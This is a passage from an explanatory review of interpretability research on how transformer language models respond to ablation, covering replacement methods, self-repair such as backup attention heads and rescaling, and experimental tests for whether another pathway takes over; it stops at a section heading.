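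Subramanian and colleagues also showed that the measured damage depends heavily on the test. In OLMo-7B, an open model, the deletion raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. A model can apparently still rank four answer choices fairly well when its predictions for ordinary text are useless.

Reliance also varies with the type of model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, one position in the lists of numbers that pass between layers holds a far larger value than any other. Removing that value made the model repeat itself endlessly, whereas removing Llama's largest value reduced accuracy only slightly. In mixture-of-experts models, *Unveiling Super Experts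 in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small set of experts that are similarly important.

Super weights are a poor target for forcing a model to use another pathway. They support nearly everything the model does, so deleting one damages every route. A useful target is important for only one task.

### Finding parts that serve one kind of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such targets with 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a version that differs in one detail and has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every feed-forward neuron:

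importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The difference in activity between the two versions shows which neurons respond to the decisive detail, and the gradient shows which ones influence the answer. A neuron that is equally active for both versions scores zero, so the method filters out most general-purpose parts.

Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) while the model worked on a different task. Averaged over six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The contrast was sharpest for language neurons. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in the other domains. The contrast was weakest for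 social reasoning neurons, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The number of neurons ablated also matters. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5 percent instead of the top 0.1 percent raised the loss within a domain from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but also raised the loss in other domains from about 2 to nearly 17.

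### What to put in place of the damaged part

Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. They also repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with other replacements. Changing the formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with the alternative values, 8.0 points with average values and 6.2 points with zeros. The contrast between domains appeared with all three replacements, but the size of the damage depended heavily on which one was used. Values from the alternative problem push the model towards a wrong answer. The 25.9-point average is therefore better evidence of how strongly these neurons can steer the output than of how badly the model does without them.

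Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which either makes the rest of the network process the input as if it were a different one or produces a combination of signals that never occurred in training. An experimenter testing whether another route can take over should keep spoofing small, because it may disrupt that route too.

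In the table, a is the component's normal output, W its weights, x the input and h the list of numbers in the residual stream.

| Method | Replacement | What it destroys | What it disturbs by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a → 0 | Everything the component adds, including any constant part | Later layers may receive a value they never met in training |
| Mean ablation | a → average of a over many inputs | Whatever varies with the input | The average itself may be a value that never occurs |
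| Resample ablation | a → a(x′), where x′ is a random other input | Information about x | Inserts information about x′ |
| Counterfactual ablation | a → a(x*), where x* is x with one relevant detail changed | The changed detail | May push the output towards the answer for x* |
| Optimal ablation | a → the constant that gives the lowest average loss | Whatever varies with the input | Less than any other constant, though seldom nothing |
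| Random masking | W → M × W, entry by entry, where each entry of M is 0 with probability q and otherwise 1 | A share q of the weights, whatever they do | Shrinks the component's sums and adds noise |
| Re-initialisation | W → new random values | Everything the component learned | Adds a meaningless signal to the stream |
| Projection | h → h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1 | Whatever the stream holds along the direction v | Weakens information in directions that overlap with v |

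Suppose a head's output always lies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. Only the variation within that range carries information about the input, but zero ablation shifts the output by about 5. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which removes only the variation. But if a neuron always outputs either 0 or 10, with a mean of 5, mean ablation gives later layers a value they have never received. Tanwar and Atanasova chose zero ablation because the results of mean ablation varied much more from model to model.

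Mean ablation and zero ablation can give very different results for super weights. The enormous activation that a super weight produces is the same size for every prompt, so replacing it with its average should change almost nothing, and an experimenter who relied on mean ablation might conclude that it is unimportant. Setting it to zero, however, would remove a constant that later layers depend on.

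Optimal ablation uses gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because inserting random values gives a loss equal to the average of the losses for those values, and none of those losses can be lower than the best constant's. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. Since all four methods remove the same information about the input, the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing.

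These ratios come from one task in a small, old model, so they may not hold elsewhere. The search also has to run again for each component and task. And an optimal constant measures how well the network could perform without any information from the component. An engineer who plans to delete the component needs the result of zero ablation instead, unless they also build the constant into the pruned model.

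An experimenter can also vary the strength of an ablation by moving a value only part of the way to its replacement.

### Damaging weights and directions

Random masking doesn't target any particular function. If it removes a share q of the weights feeding a neuron, the neuron's input shrinks by that share on average, which can disturb later layers even if no important weight is gone. Dividing the surviving weights by 1 − q corrects the average but not the noise. The result also depends on which weights the mask happens to remove, because the model relies on some more than others. A mask that removes a random 1 percent of Llama-7B's weights has a 1 percent chance of removing the super weight, which would destroy the model's ability to write. Experimenters therefore need to test several random masks and report the spread of results as well as the average.

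Re-initialisation replaces a component's weights with random ones like those it had before training. The rest of the network loses the component's useful output and receives noise in its place. The method makes most sense when further training will follow, because a layer with random weights can learn again, whereas a feed-forward layer whose weights are all zero typically gets no gradient and so stays at zero.

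Projection suits information that many components share. If researchers find that a property corresponds to a direction v in the residual stream, they can remove that direction and leave every neuron in place. When v has length 1, h·v measures how far the activation h extends along v, and projection subtracts that much of v from h. For example, if h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 3 and the result is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). Nothing remains along v, but the second number has changed from 0 to −2.4, so any later neuron that takes only this number as input receives a false signal.

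The more another direction overlaps with v, the more of it the projection removes. A direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with v keeps about 87 percent of its length, and one at right angles to v keeps all of it. Like zero ablation, projection also removes any constant amount along v, which adding back the average of h·v avoids. A later layer may write the same information into the stream again, so researchers who want to keep it out have to repeat the projection after each layer.

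### Blocking an expert in the router

In a mixture-of-experts model, masking an expert in the router, as Sharma and colleagues did, sends its tokens to other experts. Suppose a router gives four experts the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for a token, and the model runs the top two. Many models rescale the chosen weights to sum to one, which gives the first expert 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of the output and the second 0.375.

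If an experimenter masks the first expert, the second and third share the token, with 0.3 / 0.45 = 0.67 and 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33. Other kinds of damage leave the router's choice alone:

| State of the first expert | Share of first expert | Share of second expert | Share of third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.625 | 0.375 | not used |
| Masked in the router | not used | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Output set to zero | 0.625, but adds nothing | 0.375 | not used |
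| Re-initialised | 0.625, but adds noise | 0.375 | not used |

Re-initialising the expert leaves the router unchanged, so it still sends the token there, and nearly two thirds of the combined output is noise. The token never reaches the third expert, even if that expert could do the job well. Setting the output to zero avoids the noise but leaves the layer with only 0.375 of its usual total weight. Masking is the better test of whether other experts can do the work.

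Masking also has side effects. The second expert's share rises from 0.375 to 0.67, so it contributes more to the stream even though its own calculation is unchanged. The third expert processes a token it would not normally receive, and may add something unhelpful. Routers in later layers receive the altered stream, so masking one expert can also change which experts they select.

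## How later components offset the loss at once

Self-repair happens in a single pass with fixed weights, so it can only come from steps that run after the damaged component. Researchers have found several ways these later steps offset the loss.

### The name task in GPT-2 small

The best-known case is the earlier sentence about Mary and John, which ends "John gave a drink to" and which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, mapped a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of the work, in three main steps:

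1. Heads at the second "John" detect that the name has appeared before and record this in the residual stream.
2. Four later heads carry the record to the final word, "to", where it steers the next heads away from "John".
3. Three heads called name movers read from the remaining name and raise the logit of "Mary".

Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of whichever name they read from. Over many such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and ranked the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

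Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name comes next but not which name. The margin fell by only 5 percent. The researchers picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the answer and called them backup name movers. These heads had behaved less alike in the intact model, where four acted much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied "John".

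In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, removing the name movers lowered the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, while the backups' combined contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, the researchers removed the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85, so the backups' response had offset about two thirds of the loss.

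The backups can offset the loss because the damage comes late in the circuit. Removing the name movers leaves the first two steps intact, so heads in the last layers still receive the information that "John" is the repeated name.

### The Hydra effect

The name task is narrow, and GPT-2 small has only 12 layers. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 32-layer, seven-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

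They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction with the total effect of replacing that layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing the output removes the layer's direct contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need.

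Researchers compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. The late feed-forward layers also helped offset the loss, because many of them lower the logit of the top prediction in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

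The researchers called the growth in a later attention layer's effect the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when it loses one. The attention layers changed more after ablations in earlier layers, but after an ablation at layer 23, nearly all of the offset came from feed-forward layers that suppressed less. At that layer, the size of the lost direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the size of the offset. On average, the offset was incomplete at every layer past the thirteenth.

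An attention layer raises logits and also supplies information to later layers. The experiment could not show whether layer 20 replaced that information as well. It also provides little evidence about the earliest layers, which have almost no direct effect on the output even though ablating them does a great deal of harm.

Depth also affects recovery in models that don't process language. *Is One Layer Enough? (2026)* studies tabular foundation models, which predict missing entries in a table from the other rows. It compares a prediction taken immediately after a skipped layer with the model's final prediction. In several cases the immediate prediction was much worse but the final one was nearly as good as before, so later layers had repaired the damage. The TabPFN 2.5 model typically did not recover from damage to early layers.

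### Measuring how much later components repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and narrow tasks to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined the amount of repair as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Both changes refer to the correct next token. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that token's logit, and an ablation removes all of it. The change in direct effect is −0.5, and the change in logit shows what the later components did:

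| Change in logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Later components offset nothing |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | They offset part of the loss |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | They overcorrected, and the logit rose |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | They did worse without the head |

The researchers applied this to Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training text, and to several other models, including Llama-7B. To see how the network responded where a head mattered, they averaged the repair over the 2 percent of tokens on which that head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the network repaired some of the loss, but on average only part of it.

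The results were much less regular for individual tokens. Ablating the same head greatly lowered one token's logit, barely changed another's and raised a third's. Some heads had sizeable direct effects with no clear relation to the change in logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70 percent", fits single heads on ordinary text, and that one mechanism was unlikely to explain all the repair.

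### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repair comes from the rescaling before the final scores and doesn't require any head or neuron to respond. The rescaling divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, that number falls too, so everything that remains is slightly larger after the division.

For a head in the last layer with nothing after it except this division, Rushing and Nanda derived:

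change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.29. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half the loss because it applies to the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of it.

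Rescaling restores much less of the margin. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 11, to which the head contributed nothing. Rescaling raises the rival to 11.22 as well, while the correct token ends at 14.79. The margin falls from 4 to 3.57, a loss of 0.43, so rescaling has repaired only 0.07 of the 0.5. Experimenters who measure a single logit will therefore find more repair of this kind than those who measure a margin. Rescaling also cannot change which token ranks first, because it multiplies all the logits by the same number.

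S usually falls because many components push the stream in similar directions, so removing one makes the stream smaller. Rushing and Nanda checked a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, 99 percent when they used its average output, and 100 percent when they used zeros. Zero-ablating another head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head had been helping.

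Rescaling offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe this as 30 percent of the repair, but their calculation divides by the direct effect. They also clipped the ratios to between 0 and 100 percent, because the raw values were too extreme to average. As they point out, the same average could arise if rescaling more than offset the head's direct effect on about 30 percent of tokens. The figure suggests that rescaling matters, but it is a weak estimate of how much.

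### Neurons that suppress less

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons act like the subtracting neuron in the "Austin" example, so removing the head also removes their subtraction. The researchers called this anti-erasure.

Researchers ablated one attention head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in the final feed-forward layer by how much of the loss each one repaired. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in that layer, the top neuron offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. In Pythia-160M, the top neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards.

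The neurons involved varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to the repair on at most 16 percent of the tokens examined. About 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer also changed a little, in both directions, and these small changes partly cancelled out. To prevent the repair, a researcher would therefore need to find different neurons for different texts.

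### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the network only with a component present and with it removed, so it cannot show whether a later component switched on when its signal disappeared or, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, had been counteracting that signal all along.

To test this, the researchers asked four models of seven to nine billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers called the core, accounted for a little over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in steps by setting the activations of these neurons to chosen values.

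They expressed each value as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

In this formula, v is the value the experimenter inserts, m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

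Any fixed replacement amounts to a dose, but the dose differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the current statement. The table shows two invented partners, and what happens when an experimenter inserts either zero or an average of 2:

| Activation on the partner | m | Δ | Dose from inserting 0 | Dose from inserting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
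| 3 | 3.5 | −1 | −7 | −3 |

In the first row, zero ablation reverses the signal rather than just deleting it, because an activation of zero stands for the opposite answer. In the second row, the two statements' activations differ by only 1, so moving one from 4 to 0 takes it far past the other. Mean ablation has the same problem when a pair's activations are close together. Its doses were as large as 5.1 in either direction in the four models.

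Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer at each dose. They gave the later component the activation it would have on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core is at its midpoint, and the slope γ is its response to the core. The researchers called a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and one with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on.

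One neuron in the Mistral model has an own value of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. It therefore lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and it has almost no effect at a dose of −1. An experimenter who saw only the ablated model might credit the neuron with a repair of 0.40 or 0.80, depending on the replacement, even though it never supported the right answer.

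Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of the component's full range of response. They could also rank the components fairly well by strength of response using only the weights, by comparing the direction the core writes to the stream with the directions each later component reads. This is good evidence that the connection existed before the ablation, though the comparison could not distinguish counterweights from relays.

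The same experiment on the name task used two of the three name movers as the core. The swap could influence ten later heads in the circuit. Seven of them responded linearly, all offsetting the change, including five of the seven backups that the swap could influence. The strongest by far was one of the negative name movers, with a slope of −0.89. The next strongest, a backup, had a slope of −0.13. Two backups had no measurable slope. The other negative name mover had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the first negative name mover.

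### Opposition in the undamaged network

If self-repair happens because later components were already counteracting the ablated one, that opposition should be visible in an undamaged model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, but layers further apart did not. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2 in those five families.

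Two independent random lists of 4,096 numbers would almost never reach even −0.1. But layers could also oppose each other because both respond to something earlier, so the researchers changed one layer's contribution directly, in steps from complete removal to double strength. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to that contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output often pointed the same way as the missing part, most strongly in early layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this last effect might come from a separate mechanism, since complete removal puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

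Training creates the opposition. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, there was no consistent pattern after 5 percent of training, but opposition had begun to appear by 21 percent and then strengthened. Where it appeared, it was selective, with the next layer almost completely cancelling some parts of the previous layer's contribution and strengthening others by about half.

These results support the idea of standing opposition, but they do not measure quite the same thing as the dose experiments, because two layers can oppose each other in ways that never affect the right answer. One of the two families without the pattern is GPT-2, in which the backups were discovered, so a few opposing heads are apparently enough for self-repair even if whole layers do not oppose each other.

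### How much of the repair is rescaling?

Ahmad and colleagues checked whether rescaling could explain their results. For one example neuron in each of three models, they calculated how much rescaling alone could have changed the neuron's contribution. Rescaling could account for at most 4.5 percent of the observed change, and in half of the cases it worked in the opposite direction.

This seems to contradict the 2024 estimate of 30 percent, but the experiments differ, partly in their interventions. Deleting a component usually makes the stream smaller, whereas giving it the opposite activation can make the stream larger. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletion.

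The percentages also refer to different quantities. A scale ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but it lowers a neuron's contribution of −0.8 by only 0.016. Rescaling can therefore restore a good part of a lost logit while accounting for almost none of the change in a single neuron's contribution.

Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers and then looked at individual heads. When they held the normalisation at its original values, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance. Rescaling therefore adds to the repair on the name task, but most of the backups' growth has another cause.

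### Dormant backups or a standing response?

One component can fit both Gong and colleagues' description of dormant backups and Ahmad and colleagues' description of a standing response, although the two sound like opposites.

A head with an own value of 0.4 and a slope of −0.4 contributes 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, so ablating it has no effect. If an experimenter first moves the core to a dose of 0, the head contributes 0.4 and looks like a backup that has just switched on, although it follows the same line at both doses. A negative slope therefore means that a component's contribution falls as the core's rises, not that the component was harming the answer in the intact model.

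The two accounts conflict only over a head that starts to respond once the core's signal has weakened past some threshold. The successful predictions at half doses are evidence against sharp thresholds in the components that fitted the line, but they do not prove that the response is exactly linear. A gentle curve fits better, since interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the half-dose results with about a quarter of the line's squared error.

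The data from Gong and colleagues also suggest a gradual response. The eight backups' contribution was already 0.57 in the intact model, and it grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers. So "dormant" is too strong a word for the backups as a group, although it may suit some of them individually.

The case for a standing response is weaker outside these experiments. Ahmad and colleagues tested one kind of question with a one-word answer, and they chose later components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The response also stops being linear at doses well beyond −1, where it levels off. That matters because ordinary ablations often fall outside the range from −1 to 1. On the name task, mean ablation of one of the two name movers fell outside that range for 40 percent of sentence pairs, and mean ablation of the other did for 8 percent. The researchers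 accept that some components elsewhere may switch on only after damage.

The dispute matters to anyone trying to force a network onto another pathway. If the response is gradual, the amount of repair depends on how strongly they disturb the usual pathway, as well as on which pathway it is. Two teams that ablate the same head but replace its output with different values could then report different amounts of repair without either making a mistake.

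### Why networks repair themselves

Nobody deletes a model's attention heads in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce a network that tolerates their loss. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout may add to redundancy in some models, but it cannot be necessary, because DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without any form of it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that training itself might occasionally break a component while adjusting the weights, which would favour networks that still work without it.

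Self-repair may instead be a by-product of something useful. Rescaling is the clearest case, since the model divides by S to control the size of the numbers. Suppression may be another. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers reduce the loss from confident mistakes. A model that is right nine times out of ten has an average loss of 0.47 if it gives the correct token a probability of 99 percent when it is right and 1 percent when it is wrong. With more cautious probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the average loss falls to 0.33. Training would then favour components that suppress strong predictions, and those components would suppress a prediction less when an ablation weakens it.

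Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For example, at the last three digits of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might cancel the first two. This would explain why the opposition is selective and grows as the model has more context, but the researchers did not test it directly.

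Rushing and Nanda favour the idea of iterative inference, in which the stream holds a rough guess at the answer and each layer refines it. Several heads in different layers could then do the same job. The first to do it would change the stream so that later ones do less, and if an experimenter removed the first, the next would do the job instead. Two of their observations fit this idea well. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy the name. When they fed some heads' own output back into their input, those heads contributed less, as if the job were already done.

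The idea that heads make repeated attempts at the same guess does not fit every head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that heads for some basic operations, such as carrying information forward from the previous token, get little or no repair. The four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" are also hard to explain this way, because the name movers depend on those heads' output.

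## Testing whether another route took over

If a network still performs a task after damage, another route may have taken over, the damaged part may have contributed little to the task, or the measure may be too coarse to detect the loss. It makes sense to check the last two explanations before searching for a backup route, because either could account for the result without one.

### Is the measure sensitive enough?

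An experimenter can test a measure by removing every part of the network known to contribute to the task and checking that the score falls. Scores vary between samples of prompts, so a small change after damage may be noise.

Researchers often rate a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. For example, they can compare "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, with "The books on the table":

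faithfulness = shift in the circuit's verb preference / shift in the full model's verb preference

The score divides the circuit's shift in preference by the full model's, so a perfect circuit scores 1. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a prompt whose score was off by about 20, although most prompts with the same wording scored close to 1. They traced such extremes mostly to division by a very small number. For example, if the full model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 21, although the shifts differ by only 0.2. If the shifts are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.63, much closer to 1, even though the difference is larger, at 0.3. Reporting the difference as well as the ratio is therefore safer.

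The same problem can make an average unreliable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a case where resampling the prompts could move the score by roughly 122 percentage points, because an empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that small, reasonable changes in the ablation method often change a circuit's faithfulness significantly. In a task with three possible answers, replacing the ablated activations with their averages may reduce the circuit to chance, so that it is right a third of the time. Replacing them with activations from another prompt may push it towards that prompt's answer, so that it is almost always wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore measures separately how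 much a circuit changes with new prompts and with a new ablation method.

A good score can also be accidental. A forum comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that anyone who ablates many parts of a large network can get almost any result by choosing parts whose effects cancel.

### Did the damaged part matter?

Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat, so a test needs to compare the damage with the effect of removing a random part of the same size and type. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison for six tasks in five models of two to four billion weights. They scored every component on 1,000 examples of a task and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half the examples. They then ablated the circuit on 200 new examples.

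The table shows the results for one of their two scoring methods.

| | Attention heads and whole feed-forward layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's top components that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. Circuits for different tasks shared most of their feed-forward layers, so ablating one task's circuit harmed performance on the other tasks about as much. Neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied between examples, so if a single answer survives the ablation of a neuron circuit, the model may already have been using other neurons for that example before the ablation.

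The scoring method also affects which components are included in a circuit. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At the level of whole components, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

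Prompt wording can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that prompts testing verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. A researcher who maps a pathway with one wording and tests the damage with another may therefore mistake the pathway that always handled the second wording for a replacement.

The name movers in GPT-2 small directly contributed 2.52 to the margin between the two names, but removing them lowered that margin by only 0.28. This difference justifies a search for a backup.

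### Removing a second part

The simplest test is to remove the suspected backup too. When Gong and colleagues removed the eight known backups but left the name movers in place, the margin fell by 0.30. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.30, compared with the roughly 0.58 expected if they worked independently. Because this is a margin rather than accuracy, the extra drop doesn't come from an answer crossing a threshold, as it could have in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues.

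This test requires a suspect. To find one, Gong and colleagues introduced conditional co-ablation, which scores each component by how much its ablation effect grows once the main set is gone:

score = size of effect with the main set removed − size of effect with the main set present

This method measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. If every logit changes by the same amount, the size is zero, as it should be, because the softmax would give the same probabilities. The method doesn't require the right answer, but the experimenter has to supply the main set.

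Two components are enough to show why the intact model may not reveal a backup. Suppose the right answer's logit is:

logit = 2 × [q + (1 − q) × b]

Here q is 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is removed. Component b is a backup with an activation of 1. Component n also has an activation of 1 but does not affect the logit.

| Removed | Logit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| b alone | 2 |
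| n alone | 2 |
| Main component | 2 |
| Main component and b | 0 |
| Main component and n | 2 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, and removing either leaves the output unchanged. Their gradients are also both zero, because the factor 1 − q cancels any small change in b. Any score based on these three quantities is therefore the same for b and n. After the main component is removed, removing b lowers the output by 2, while removing n still has no effect.

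Gong and colleagues tested the method on the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three name movers. The table gives the probability that each score ranks a random known backup head above a random other head. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
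| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The third score does worse than the fourth because it also ranks heads highly if they were important before the damage. The fourth score filters out those heads by subtracting each head's effect in the intact network.

The 0.941 score overstates the method's precision. With only eight backups among 141 heads, a high score still leaves room for false alarms, and only four of the top eight heads were known backups. One score from the intact model came close, at 0.93, by finding heads whose output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This is consistent with the two-component example, which covers only scores that look at each component separately. Comparing the intact model's components with one another may reveal clues to a backup.

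### Does the backup carry the load?

A component can become more important after damage without offsetting any of the loss. The test for an offset is to freeze the suspected backup at its normal output after removing the main set. For the known backups, this removed a further 0.57 of the margin, as described earlier.

Freezing the eight heads that co-ablation ranked highest caused a loss of 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight caused an average loss of 0.27, but the standard deviation was 0.37, so they are a weak comparison. Freezing the eight heads with the best gradient scores caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a known backup. Removing the name movers cannot affect heads that run before them, so this loss must come from later heads, perhaps the negative name movers, which normally suppress less after the damage. Freezing therefore identifies heads that take part in the repair,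 but it doesn't distinguish backups from heads that help by suppressing less.

Freezing a component at its pre-damage activation can also fail to reveal a backup. In the two-component example, b has the same activation before and after the damage, so freezing it would change nothing even though the answer now depends on b.

The size of the accuracy drop can't replace these tests. Accuracy was 71 percent after removing the name movers and the known backups, and 18 percent after removing the name movers and the eight heads with the best gradient scores. Choosing heads by the largest drop would therefore have picked the wrong ones.

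### Controls

A random control set is useful only if it could plausibly have produced the same result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. This is easy to do in a large network, because most random sets contain little that matters to the task.

For a harder test, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far their removal moved the output. They then reran co-ablation on new prompts with these groups in place of the name movers. The probability of ranking a known backup above another head fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to just any disturbance of that size.

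They also checked several other explanations:

- **Rescaling.** When they froze the normalisation at its original values, the figure rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling had been adding noise to the scores of other heads.
- **The replacement value.** With averages, values from other prompts or random noise in place of zeros, the figure stayed between 0.96 and 0.98.
- **The wording.** Two other sentence templates gave 0.93 and 0.92.
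- **The list of backups.** Wang and colleagues had found the known backups by removing the name movers, which might favour a similar method. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list of five heads using only the intact model. Co-ablation scored 0.983 on it, and removing heads one at a time scored 0.444.

The evidence is weaker outside this task. Gong and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 small with four kinds of main set and measured how much each head contributed to the repair. The correlation with the co-ablation score averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed four heads that help continue repeated text, along with ten more chosen by co-ablation. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, by a factor of 6.7 on average. But choosing the ten by the intact model's gradient score worked just as well, with a factor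 of 6.9. Nobody has a list of known backups for these models, so the experiment cannot show which method found more of them.

### States the network never met in training

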